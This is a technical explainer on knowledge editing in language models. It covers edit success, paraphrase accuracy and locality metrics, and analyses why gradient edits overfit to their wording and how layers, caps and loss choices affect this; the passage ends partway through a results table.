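# Overfitting in gradient-based model editing: edit success, rephrased inputs and the number of parameters changed

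## What model editing is and how an edit is scored

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing one or a few facts in a trained language model. A language model predicts how a text continues, and it stores what it has learned about the world in its weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. No single weight stores a fact such as who founded Microsoft, so an editor can't look up a wrong entry and overwrite it, as a database administrator can. The editor has to find a change to the weights that makes the model give the new answer only where it applies.

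Models need editing because they learn some facts wrongly and because other facts change. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Retraining on newer text would fix this, but *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) points out that large networks are usually deployed as fixed artefacts and that full retraining is expensive. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) adds that a firm may have analysed and tested its production model's predictions at length, and wants the predictions it isn't correcting to stay the same.

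Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and answer. For example, "Microsoft was founded by Bill Gates" becomes (Microsoft, founded by, Bill Gates). An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the old answer $o$ with a new one, $o^*$. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) use an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. Researchers often use false facts because an edit would be too easy if the model already found the new answer likely. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to earlier tests.

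The edit trains the model on the edit prompt, here "Microsoft was founded by", with "Steve Jobs" as the wanted continuation. A good edit would also change the answer to "Who established Microsoft?" to Steve Jobs. The model would still answer "Who is the founder of Amazon?" with Jeff Bezos. Its answer to a two-step question, "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?", would change from Harvard, where Gates studied, to Reed College, where Jobs did. The two-step question is the hardest of the four prompts because the model has to combine the new fact with one it already had.

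### Three scores and two datasets

The standard definitions come from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*. They divide all possible inputs into those inside the scope of the edit, where the answer should change, and those outside it, where nothing should. Write $f(x)$ for the answer that the original model ranks highest on input $x$, and $f'(x)$ for the edited model's. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ edits with edit prompts $x_i$ and new answers $o_i^*$,

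$$\text{edit success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f'(x_i)=o_i^*\right].$$

Paraphrase accuracy is the same average taken over $M$ rephrasings $p_j$ of the edit prompts:

$$\text{paraphrase accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[f'(p_j)=o_j^*\right].$$

Locality is an average over $K$ unrelated questions $u_k$, and it compares the model with its former self:

$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[f'(u_k)=f(u_k)\right].$$

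That last formula doesn't measure whether the model's answers are true, so a model that was wrong about Amazon before the edit and is wrong in the same way afterwards gets full marks. Yao and colleagues note that, by default, researchers apply one edit, score the model, and undo the edit before moving on to the next. Sequential editing, in which the edits accumulate in the same model, is a harder test.

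*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) still uses the same three averages, but their names vary between papers. Edit success is also called reliability or efficacy, paraphrase accuracy generalisation, generality or equivalence accuracy, and locality specificity or retain accuracy. Some papers use a familiar name for a different quantity. Mitchell and colleagues' "edit success" averages over both the edit prompt and its rephrasings, which hides the gap between them. De Cao and colleagues' "reliability" includes leaving the model's other facts intact.

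Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. Levy, Seo and colleagues introduced the older one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017). They wanted to train systems that extract facts from text, and had crowdworkers write 1,192 question templates for 120 relations, usually with several wordings for each relation. Editing researchers adopted the dataset because it already included rephrased questions, and De Cao and colleagues made more by machine-translating questions into German and back.

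Meng and colleagues built the other dataset, CounterFact, specifically for editing. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a false fact with two rephrasings of the edit prompt and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true. For instance, an edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris would come with prompts about other places in Seattle, which the edited model should still locate there.

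Scores on zsRE and CounterFact are not directly comparable. An edit succeeds on zsRE only if the new answer is the model's most probable one, whereas on CounterFact, as *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) explains, the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. An edit can therefore count as a success on CounterFact even when a third answer is more probable than both. Either score can also change when the model has to generate its answer without the tester supplying the earlier words, which is why *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results both ways.

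The gap is widest for locality. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on edits from both datasets. On zsRE, accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 24.2 percent to 23.2 percent after editing. On CounterFact, the share of neighbouring subjects for which the old answer still scored higher than the new one fell from 78.1 percent to 40.4 percent. The unrelated questions in zsRE cover so many topics that they seldom test the facts an edit has damaged.

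Yao and colleagues object to rephrasing questions by translating them out of English and back, because the result often differs from the original by only a word or two. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) still describes zsRE's rephrasings as back-translations. De Cao and colleagues found that every method they tried scored higher on human rephrasings than on back-translated ones, although near-copies of the original might seem easier. They suspect that the back-translations sometimes change the meaning or read badly.

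### How the weights get changed

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and editing methods differ in which layers they change and how they compute the new weights. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the edit, using gradient descent to adjust the weights step by step until the new answer is more probable. Learned editors, such as MEND (by Mitchell and colleagues), first train a second network on many practice edits to turn the raw gradient for a new edit into a more targeted weight change. Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME (by Meng and colleagues) and its successor MEMIT, find the layers that matter for recalling a fact and then use a formula to compute the weight change there.

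Two variants of fine-tuning are often used as baselines. FT does not limit how far the weights can move, while FT-L edits a chosen layer and caps how far each weight can move. Yao and colleagues also cover methods that leave the original weights unchanged, for example by storing edits in a memory that the system checks before it answers. These methods do not require choosing how many of the model's own weights to change.

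### Why one training sentence invites overfitting

A machine learning model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples along with the pattern they share. For example, a spam filter trained on too few messages may learn to rely on one sender's name. An overfit model usually scores high on its training examples and low on new ones. The usual remedy is more training data, because the accidental details vary from example to example while the pattern stays the same.

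An edit is trained on one example, such as completing "Microsoft was founded by" with "Steve Jobs". Every feature of that prompt, including the company's name, the verb and the word order, predicts the answer perfectly, so many rules fit the training data without error. The model could learn to give "Steve Jobs" only after this exact string, or whenever Microsoft comes up, or whenever a question is about founders. It could also learn the intended rule, which is to give "Steve Jobs" whenever it is asked who founded Microsoft, however the question is worded.

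Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, describe editing in terms of probability. Let $p$ be the distribution that the model is trained to match. It covers only the training text, so any other question $z$ has $p(z)=0$. Training reduces the divergence between $p$ and the model's own distribution, and that divergence can reach zero whatever the model does with $z$. Many models, perhaps infinitely many, therefore fit the edit equally well but differ on everything else. Ye and colleagues argue that inductive bias determines which of these models training produces. Inductive bias means everything apart from the data that influences this result, including the state of the model before the edit, the layers that the method may change and the learning rate.

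This argument shows that perfect edit success, taken alone, is very weak evidence about any other question. It does not prove that edits must fail on rephrasings. A model that already treats "founded" and "established" as near-synonyms may carry a change from one to the other, and several methods score above 90 percent on rephrased prompts.

### Two failures that share a name

Mitchell and colleagues write that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, and that this damages both generality and locality. Those are different kinds of damage, and calling both "overfitting" has caused a lot of confusion.

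Wording memorisation is high edit success with low paraphrase accuracy: the new answer appears for the trained wording and goes missing when someone rephrases the question. Editing Overfit is the term of Zhang and colleagues for the new answer turning up where it does not belong. In their definition, the edited model becomes more likely to give $o^*$ to questions that involve the subject or the relation of the edit, even though the correct answer is something else. In their pure forms, the two would look like this:

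| Question | Correct after the edit | Wording memorisation | Editing Overfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Microsoft was founded by" | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs |
| "Who established Microsoft?" | Steve Jobs | Bill Gates | Steve Jobs |
| "Who is the founder of Amazon?" | Jeff Bezos | Jeff Bezos | Steve Jobs |
| "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?" | Reed College | Harvard | Steve Jobs |

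The second row shows how a model can have one failure without the other. If the edit's trigger is too narrow, the model misses the rephrased prompt but its answer about Amazon doesn't change. An edit with too broad a trigger gets the rephrased prompt right only because the model now answers "Steve Jobs" to almost any similar prompt. A badly damaged model can therefore still have high paraphrase accuracy.

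Zhang and colleagues measured both failures on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, using EVOKE, a benchmark they built for the purpose. FT-L made the new answer more probable than the old one on 99.81 percent of edit prompts but on only 45.44 percent of rephrasings. On two-step questions, where the new answer is never a sensible reply, its average probability was 3.28 percent, up from 0.27 percent in the unedited model. ROME scored 99.90 percent on edit prompts and 99.27 percent on rephrasings, but the new answer's average probability on the two-step questions was 41.03 percent. FT's results were similar to ROME's on all three measures. Zhang and colleagues are wary of giving FT-L much credit for its lower probability on the two-step questions, because a weak edit has little effect on other prompts. That seems right, but the two failures are still distinct.

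Newer models show the same split. When Ye and colleagues applied FT to Llama-3.1-8B, edit success was 100 percent and paraphrase accuracy was 98.69 percent, so the edit would look excellent on the older scores. But the model also favored the new answer in 92.22 percent of questions about the same relation and a different subject, up from 10.44 percent before editing. *KLOD* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two recent fine-tuning methods, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE. Both do well on edit prompts and rephrasings, but their locality falls sharply on CounterFact.

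An edit can also fail in both ways at once. Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine with the prompt "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After one learned editor had made the change, GPT-2 XL continued a sentence about "my favorite scientist" Pierre Curie by still crediting him with the discovery of polonium. It also completed "Robert A. Millikan's area of work is" with "medicine", although Millikan was a physicist too. An edit triggered by the phrase "area of work is" would explain both results, since it would miss other wordings about Curie and apply to other people.

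Definitions of overfitting differ. Meng and colleagues call the failure to generalise "overfitting" and the spread of the new answer to unrelated subjects "underfitting", but Zhang and colleagues count that spread as overfitting. Editing Overfit also differs from low locality. Locality falls whenever an unrelated answer changes, even to nonsense, while Editing Overfit requires the new answer itself to appear where it does not belong. Locality does not cover the college question at all, because a good edit should change its answer.

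### The claim about parameters

A common claim is that letting an edit change more weights improves edit success but lowers accuracy on paraphrases, because the model memorises the wording of the edited sentence. The reasoning is the same as for ordinary overfitting. With more adjustable weights, gradient descent has more ways to fit one sentence, and many of them may depend on its wording. Restricting the edit to one layer rules out most of these ways.

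When De Cao and colleagues write that fine-tuning a single layer "prevents over-fitting", they mean that it preserves the model's other answers, so the remark supports this claim less than it appears to. They also find that single-layer fine-tuning does poorly on rephrasings in the fact-checking task, and conclude that it "overfits to specific inputs". The number of parameters changed is also easy to confuse with the size of the update. In Meng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J, FT and FT-L each changed a single layer, but they scored 96.6 and 47.9 percent on CounterFact's rephrasings. A fair test has to vary how many weights can change without also varying how much they change. If the claim is right, an edit that can change every layer should then produce "Steve Jobs" more often than a one-layer edit does after "Microsoft was founded by", and less often after "Who established Microsoft?"

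## How a gradient edit is made, and why it can depend on the wording

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each point it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. To edit the model by gradient descent, an editor first needs a measure of how far the model is from giving the new answer. The usual choice is the negative log probability of the new answer after the edit prompt $x$. If the answer has $K$ tokens $o^*_1,\dots,o^*_K$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, this loss is

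$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P_\theta\left(o^*_k \mid x, o^*_1,\dots,o^*_{k-1}\right).$$

In the Microsoft example, the first term depends on the probability of "Steve" after "Microsoft was founded by", and the second on the probability of "Jobs" after "Microsoft was founded by Steve". The loss is 0 when the model is certain of both tokens, and about 13.8 when it gives each a probability of one in a thousand. The formula includes neither the old answer, "Bill Gates", nor any other wording of the question. The old answer becomes less likely only because probabilities have to add up to one.

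### The step and the stopping rule

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each weight how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent then moves every weight that the edit may change a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The editor then recomputes the loss and takes another step, repeating until a stopping rule applies. Many editors use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

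Whoever makes the edit also has to choose which weights it can change. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP has two weight matrices. Meng and colleagues fine-tune only the second, the down-projection, in a single layer. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tune both matrices in each of the last three layers, six in total.

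The stopping rules also differ. De Cao and colleagues stop once the model's output has changed, or after 100 steps. Meng and colleagues stop when the loss reaches 0.03, which for a one-token answer means a probability of 97 percent. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) uses a loss of 0.01, equivalent to a probability of 99 percent for such an answer, and allows at most 25 steps. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) stops after 25 steps.

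| Recipe | Model | Weights that may change | Learning rate | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, fine-tuning | GPT-J | six MLP matrices, last three layers | 0.000005 | aims for under 100 steps |
| Meng and colleagues, FT | GPT-J | one MLP matrix, layer 21 | 0.0005 | loss of 0.03 |
| *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning*, FT | GPT-2 XL, Llama3-8B | one MLP matrix, layer 1 | 0.00005 | loss of 0.01 or 25 steps |
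| *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, FT-M | Llama-3.1-8B | one MLP matrix, layer 21 | 0.0005 | 25 steps |

The first two recipes edit the same model, but one uses a learning rate a hundred times smaller and changes six times as many matrices. If their paraphrase accuracy differed, that difference alone would not show which of the two choices caused it. Mitchell and colleagues set the learning rate separately for each model because a large rate damaged locality and a small one made edits slow.

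### The cap in FT-L

FT-L adds a limit on how far the weights can move. The idea comes from Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, who wanted to change some facts without disturbing the rest. Ideally they would have minimised the loss on the changed facts while keeping the loss on all the other facts from rising by more than a small amount. Checking every other fact during training costs too much, so they put a limit on the weights in its place:

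$$\text{minimise } L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i\,|\theta_i-\theta_{0,i}|\le\epsilon,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the set of original weights. They also tried limiting the Euclidean distance between the old and new weights, but the limit on the largest single change gave more stable results. If the cap is too small the new facts don't take hold, and if it is too large the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning again, which left almost none of the unmodified facts intact.

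Zhu and colleagues designed the cap to protect other facts, and they tested it under easier conditions than most later work. They changed many facts at once. They also tested each fact with a question worded differently from the training text. For example, a model that learned a new answer to "What is the continent that Della Pia Glacier is located?" then had to answer "What continent is Della Pia Glacier found on?" Their accuracy on changed facts therefore measures something closer to paraphrase accuracy than to edit success.

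De Cao and colleagues doubted that such a limit could achieve even its own purpose. A language model's output is a highly non-linear function of its weights, so a tiny change in the weights can completely change the output for many inputs. Their editor instead limits how much the model's output probabilities change on other questions, however far the weights move.

Meng and colleagues apply the cap after every step by clamping any weight that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. On its first step, Adam moves each weight up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, unless the weight's gradient is vanishingly small. The learning rate is 0.0005 and the cap on GPT-J is 0.00005, so the first step is ten times the cap, and clamping leaves nearly every weight at its limit. Later steps can do little except move weights from one limit to the other. On GPT-2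 XL the cap equals the learning rate, so the weights also reach their limits in one step.

Their FT and FT-L also edit different layers of GPT-J. They searched over layers and chose layer 21 for FT and layer 0 for FT-L. The gap between the two methods' scores on CounterFact's rephrasings therefore reflects the choice of layer as well as the cap.

A cap on single weights also lets the whole update grow as more weights become free. If $n$ weights can each move by up to $\epsilon$, the update can have a Euclidean length of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, so freeing ten equal layers instead of one raises the maximum length by a factor of about 3.2. An experimenter can compensate by tightening the cap, but this also changes which models the edit can reach. Zhu and colleagues point out that, once the cap is set to avoid overfitting, full-model and one-layer fine-tuning explore very different sets of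 models, and the full-model set doesn't contain the one-layer set. Editing all layers can reproduce any one-layer edit only if both have the same limits.

### Which answer tokens the loss covers

Published descriptions of FT-L also disagree about the loss. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), FT-L uses the model's prediction at a single position, the last token, to raise the probability of all the answer tokens at once. *KLOD* specifies that this is the last token of the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead says that FT-L trains only on the last token of the answer.

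The two accounts are equivalent for a one-token answer but differ for "Steve Jobs". On the first account, the edit raises the probability of both "Steve" and "Jobs" as the word straight after "by". These probabilities can sum to at most 1, so the average loss is lowest when each is one half, and it can't fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore never reaches a stopping threshold of 0.03 and runs to its step limit. The loss also doesn't favour "Steve" as the first word. On Yang and colleagues' account, training teaches the model to write "Jobs" once "Steve" is already there, but never to write "Steve".

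FT-M removes the problem by using the loss at the start of this section, which covers every answer token in its proper place and excludes the model's predictions of the prompt. In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, both methods trained the same layer of Llama2-7b-chat. On zsRE, FT-L scored 53.93 percent and FT-M scored 99.98 percent on a measure that combines edit prompts with rephrasings. The number of trainable weights was the same, so it can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues also attribute FT-L's zero or near-zero edit success after 1,000 edits to the last-token loss.

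Gradient edits work less well when the answer is long. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, studied edits that insert whole passages of text. In earlier results they collected for Llama3-8B-Instruct, FT-L scored 11.39 for word overlap with the wanted passage, while their unedited model scored 23.67. Xiong and colleagues conclude that poor settings caused the failures, not fine-tuning itself.

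The labels also vary between papers. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) uses "FT" for the method with the cap, and *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses "FT-L" for one-layer training without the cap. A low score for FT-L may therefore come from the cap, the layer or the loss.

### Low-rank adapters

An adapter leaves the original matrix $W$ frozen and trains a small addition to it. In a low-rank adapter, the addition is the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 has $2\times 8\times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$, or 0.4 percent as many. AdaLoRA, the version that most editing papers use, also adjusts the rank of the adapter for each matrix. Xiong and colleagues say it trains on all the answer tokens, as FT-M does,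 usually with the adapters in the attention part of the model.

The number of trainable weights is far larger than the number of ways a single short edit can change a matrix, as explained next. Adapters are therefore a weaker test of the claim about parameters than they might seem, even though they cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of hundreds.

### Why an edit reaches some prompts and misses others

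Take one matrix $W$ in the model. It receives a list of numbers $a$, the activations that earlier parts of the model have computed from the prompt, and outputs $y = Wa$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, which says how the output should change to make "Steve Jobs" more likely. By the chain rule the gradient for the matrix is the product of the two, $g\,a^\top$, so one step of gradient descent changes the matrix by

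$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^\top.$$

Now give the edited model a different prompt, with activations $a'$ at the same matrix. The output changes by

$$\Delta W\,a' = -\eta\, g\,(a\cdot a').$$

The dot product $a\cdot a'$ multiplies the matching entries of the two lists of activations and adds up the results, so it is large when the same entries are large in both. The new prompt therefore receives the same correction as the edit prompt, scaled by this dot product. If the dot product is zero, the edit doesn't change the matrix's output for the new prompt.

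Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace this result to work on the perceptron in the 1960s. They write the trained layer as its original matrix plus the sum, over all training examples, of each example's error signal times its input. The layer then works like a memory that compares every new input with all the training inputs. Irie and colleagues applied this to networks trained on thousands of examples, whereas an edit adds one short sentence to the memory. The edit's effect on a later question therefore depends on how closely the question resembles that sentence.

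In a language model, each token of the prompt has its own activations, and the gradient is a sum of such products over the tokens. The models in most editing experiments read from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft was started by" therefore have identical activations at their first two words in every layer. An edit that acts through the word "Microsoft" would carry over well from one to the other, but it would carry over equally well to "Microsoft was sued by". In "Who established Microsoft?" the company's name comes after other words, so its activations are different, and the edit carries over only to the extent that the model represents the name similarly in both places.

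When an edit changes only one matrix, the matrix's inputs come from earlier weights that don't change, so the overlaps $a\cdot a'$ stay fixed throughout training. Under plain gradient descent, every step changes the matrix only along the activations of the tokens in the training sentence. With five tokens, the total change has a rank of at most five, even if all 16.8 million weights are free to move. A rank-8 adapter could represent this change exactly, though gradient descent on the adapter might not find it. This limit on rank doesn't hold under Adam, which rescales each weight separately. For a single token, Adam's first step replaces every activation in $a$ with its sign. The overlap becomes $\operatorname{sign}(a)\cdot a'$, and a weak activation on the edit prompt gets as large a weight change as a strong one.

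### Adding up the layers

For an edit that changes several layers, the relevant quantity is the lead of the new answer over the old one, $m = z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}}$, where each $z$ is a logit. Suppose that only these two answers compete. Let $b_{\ell t}$ be the backward signal in layer $\ell$ at token $t$ of the edit prompt, meaning the gradient of $m$ with respect to that layer's output, and let primes mark the same quantities for another prompt $x'$. To a first approximation, a small step changes the lead on $x'$ by

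$$\Delta m(x') \approx \eta\,(1-p)\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t,u}\left(b_{\ell t}\cdot b'_{\ell u}\right)\left(a_{\ell t}\cdot a'_{\ell u}\right),$$

where $p$ is the current probability of the new answer on the edit prompt, and $t$ and $u$ run over the tokens of the two prompts. Each layer contributes its overlap in activations, weighted by the overlap in backward signals. The second overlap matters because two prompts can have similar activations in a layer that then affects their answers in different ways. The factor $1-p$ shrinks as the edit succeeds, which is why plain gradient descent slows down near the end.

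The double sum is an empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the weights act on two inputs. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the general formula for a classifier trained one example at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to language models, considering only the first output token to keep the mathematics manageable. It also writes out the remaining error, which grows with the square of the learning rate.

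The approximation is more reliable the less the similarities change during training. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* notes that they can change. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found them fairly stable in an experiment with handwritten digits. For language model fine-tuning, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence for a weaker property, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same.

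Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more directly in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They asked why fine-tuning a model with 100 million or more weights on a couple of dozen examples does not lead to overfitting, a puzzle much like the one raised by the claim about parameters. They extended the kernel to Adam and ran experiments on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved as the kernel predicts when they phrased a task as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning does not necessarily stay in this kernel regime on its own, but that a penalty for moving away from the original weights can keep it there.

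None of this work tested single-fact edits. Raising one answer's probability from near zero to 99 percent within 25 steps is an abrupt change, and in an all-layer edit the activations in later layers shift as the earlier layers change. The formula is a reasonable guide to which prompts an edit will affect first, but it predicts exact probabilities poorly.

### An example with numbers

As an illustration with hypothetical numbers, suppose the old answer leads the new one by 4 logits on every prompt, and the backward signals are equal, so only the overlap of activations matters. A prompt's similarity $s$ is its overlap with the edit prompt divided by the edit prompt's overlap with itself. If the edit raises the new answer's logit relative to the old answer's by $D$ on the edit prompt, it raises it by $sD$ on a prompt with similarity $s$, and the answer flips when $sD$ exceeds 4.

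The table shows the new answer's final lead over the old one for edits of three sizes. A negative number means the model still scores the old answer higher.

| Prompt | Similarity | Edit adds 4.5 | Edit adds 7.5 | Edit adds 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 1.00 | +0.50 | +3.50 | +16.00 |
| Close paraphrase | 0.90 | +0.05 | +2.75 | +14.00 |
| Distant paraphrase | 0.30 | −2.65 | −1.75 | +2.00 |
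| Unrelated question | 0.25 | −2.88 | −2.13 | +1.00 |

The smallest edit adds 4.05 on the close paraphrase, which is barely enough to flip it, and 1.35 on the distant one, which is not enough. A tester with one paraphrase of each kind would report perfect edit success and a paraphrase accuracy of 50 percent. This mild wording memorisation arises because the correction weakens as the wording gets less similar, without the model storing the sentence as a string.

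The largest edit flips the answers to both paraphrases, so its paraphrase accuracy is perfect. It also flips the answer to the unrelated question, because that question gains 5 logits. This is how a badly damaged model can score well on rephrasings, although the arithmetic is least reliable for an edit this large.

The middle column shows the effect of an ordinary stopping rule. With two competing answers, a loss of 0.03 requires the new answer to lead by about 3.5 logits. It starts 4 logits behind, so training has to add 7.5. An edit that stops as soon as the answer flips and one that continues to a loss of 0.03 both have perfect edit success, but the first changes the answer only on prompts with a similarity close to 1, while the second changes it on those above about 0.53.

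An edit that adds between 13.3 and 16 logits would change the answer to the distant paraphrase but not to the unrelated question. This range exists only because the paraphrase is slightly more similar to the edit prompt than the unrelated question is. If the unrelated question were more similar, any update large enough to change the answer to the paraphrase would also change the answer to the unrelated question. A longer or stronger edit changes the answers to more prompts, but not the order in which they change. To change the order, the editor has to change how much the prompts overlap with the edit prompt, for instance by choosing other layers or training on more than one wording.

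### Why an extra layer can help or hurt

Let $s_\ell$ be a paraphrase's similarity to the edit prompt within layer $\ell$, now including the backward signals, and let $w_\ell$ be that layer's share of the total effect on the edit prompt. The shares are never negative and add up to one, and the similarity for the whole edit is

$$s = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, s_\ell.$$

In this approximation, the transfer of an all-layer edit is a weighted average of the transfer each layer would give alone, so it can't be better than the best layer's or worse than the worst layer's. Letting the edit change another layer raises the average if that layer represents the two wordings more similarly than the layers already in use do, and lowers it if less similarly. The number of weights in a layer affects the result only through the layer's share of the average.

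Suppose layer A has a similarity of 0.9 for some paraphrase, layer B has 0.3, and both have the same effect on the edit prompt. Editing both gives a similarity of 0.6. If the old answer again leads by 4 logits and training stops once the edit prompt has gained 4.5, editing layer A alone adds 4.05 to the paraphrase and changes its answer, while editing both layers adds only 2.7 and doesn't. This fits the claim about parameters, but starting with layer B gives the opposite result. If the edit adds 7.5 logits to the edit prompt, editing layer B alone adds 2.25 to the paraphrase, which is too little to change its answer, while editing both layers adds 4.5, which is enough.

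The result also depends on what the experimenter keeps constant. If the edit takes a fixed number of steps and each layer adds 4.5 logits on the edit prompt, then updating both adds 9 there and $4.05+1.35=5.4$ on the paraphrase. The two-layer edit raises the paraphrase logit more than either layer alone because the update is twice as strong. Experimenters who fix the number of steps could therefore conclude that extra layers improve paraphrase accuracy, while those who train every edit to the same loss could conclude that extra layers reduce it, even with the same model and layers.

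Real layers differ in this way. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one location at a time, nearly every location reached almost perfect edit success, but paraphrase accuracy varied notably from layer to layer. This result fits the weighted average, although the researchers scored 1,000 edits trained together and did not measure the overlaps.

The same reasoning suggests that an adapter with far fewer weights need not depend less on the wording. Low-rank adapters commonly start with $B$ at zero and $A$ random. The first step then changes only $B$, and the overlap between two prompts becomes $(Aa)\cdot(Aa')$, which compares the activations after $A$ has compressed them. A random compression roughly preserves dot products if the rank is high enough. Malladi and colleagues used the kernel view to explain why such methods work, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*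 credits that line of work with a bound on the difference between the kernels of adapter training and full fine-tuning. If the two kernels are close and full fine-tuning of those matrices fails to change the answer to a question, an adapter edit of the same strength will probably fail too.

### Many models fit the same edit

Ye and colleagues argue that the edit data don't determine the model's behaviour on other prompts, and the overlap calculation makes this concrete. Suppose one matrix takes 1,000 inputs and the edit depends on a single token, with activations $a$. Once an editor has found a change $\Delta W$ that produces the new answer, adding to it any matrix $C$ with $Ca=0$ leaves the output on the edit prompt unchanged. $C$ can do anything in the 999 other independent input directions. Unless the paraphrase's activations are an exact multiple of $a$, different choices of $C$, all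 with the same loss, can make the matrix produce the output for Steve Jobs on the paraphrase, restore the output for Bill Gates, or produce nonsense.

Ye and colleagues take the general version of this idea from learning theory and distinguish two ways in which data can fail to single out a model. Two models may give different answers to prompts that the data do not cover, or they may give the same answers to every prompt but have different weights. Only the first case affects paraphrase accuracy. They focus mainly on questions that combine several facts, but they define uncovered prompts as all those absent from both the edit and earlier training, which includes any new rephrasing.

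Training nevertheless ends with one particular model. Plain gradient descent on a single matrix only adds multiples of $a^\top$, so it reaches the candidate in which $C$ is zero, which is the smallest change that makes the edit. This is an example of inductive bias, because the result is determined by the algorithm and not by the data. Adam has a different inductive bias, and a cap on the weights imposes another.

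The choice made a large difference in Ye and colleagues' results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the learned editor MEND came within one point of FT's edit success, but its paraphrase accuracy was 77.55 percent, about 21 points lower than FT's. On Mistral-7B, FT scored 99.37 percent on rephrasings and MEND 67.46 percent, although MEND's edit success was also lower there, at 95.25 percent. An engineering setting such as the learning rate can also count as an inductive bias. MEMIT uses gradient descent to find the internal representation it will write into the model, usually with a learning rate of 0.5. When Ye and colleagues lowered that rate to 0.01, MEMIT's edits spread to questions where they did not belong less than the edits of MEMIT-LTI did, a variant that several of the same researchers had designed earlier to reduce such spreading.

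The argument does not imply that edits will fail on rephrasings. It applies equally to all training on finite text, including the original training of the language model, which generalises well to new sentences. Training an edit on ten wordings would still leave the model's behaviour on an eleventh undetermined in this strict sense, even if the overlaps made a failure unlikely.

It also doesn't follow from this argument that changing more weights lowers paraphrase accuracy. Without a cap, every one-layer edit is also a possible all-layer edit, so freeing more layers enlarges the set of models that fit the edit. But editing one layer already allows infinitely many such models, some of which handle paraphrases well and some badly. Accuracy falls only if gradient descent picks a worse model from the larger set. According to the weighted average, this happens when the representations of the rephrased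 question and the edit prompt are less similar in the added layers than in the original layer.

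## How the size and length of the update affect rephrased inputs

The size of an update can vary even when the number of trainable weights is fixed. A tighter cap on the update or a lower learning rate keeps the weights closer to their starting values, and stopping earlier usually does too. If paraphrase accuracy depends on these settings, their effect can be mistaken for an effect of the number of trainable weights.

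### With and without a cap

Unlike FT, FT-L caps the size of the update. Zhang and colleagues ran both on three models and measured how often the edited model made the new answer more probable than the old one. Each table cell gives the percentage for edit prompts, then for rephrasings.

| Model | Unedited | FT | FT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
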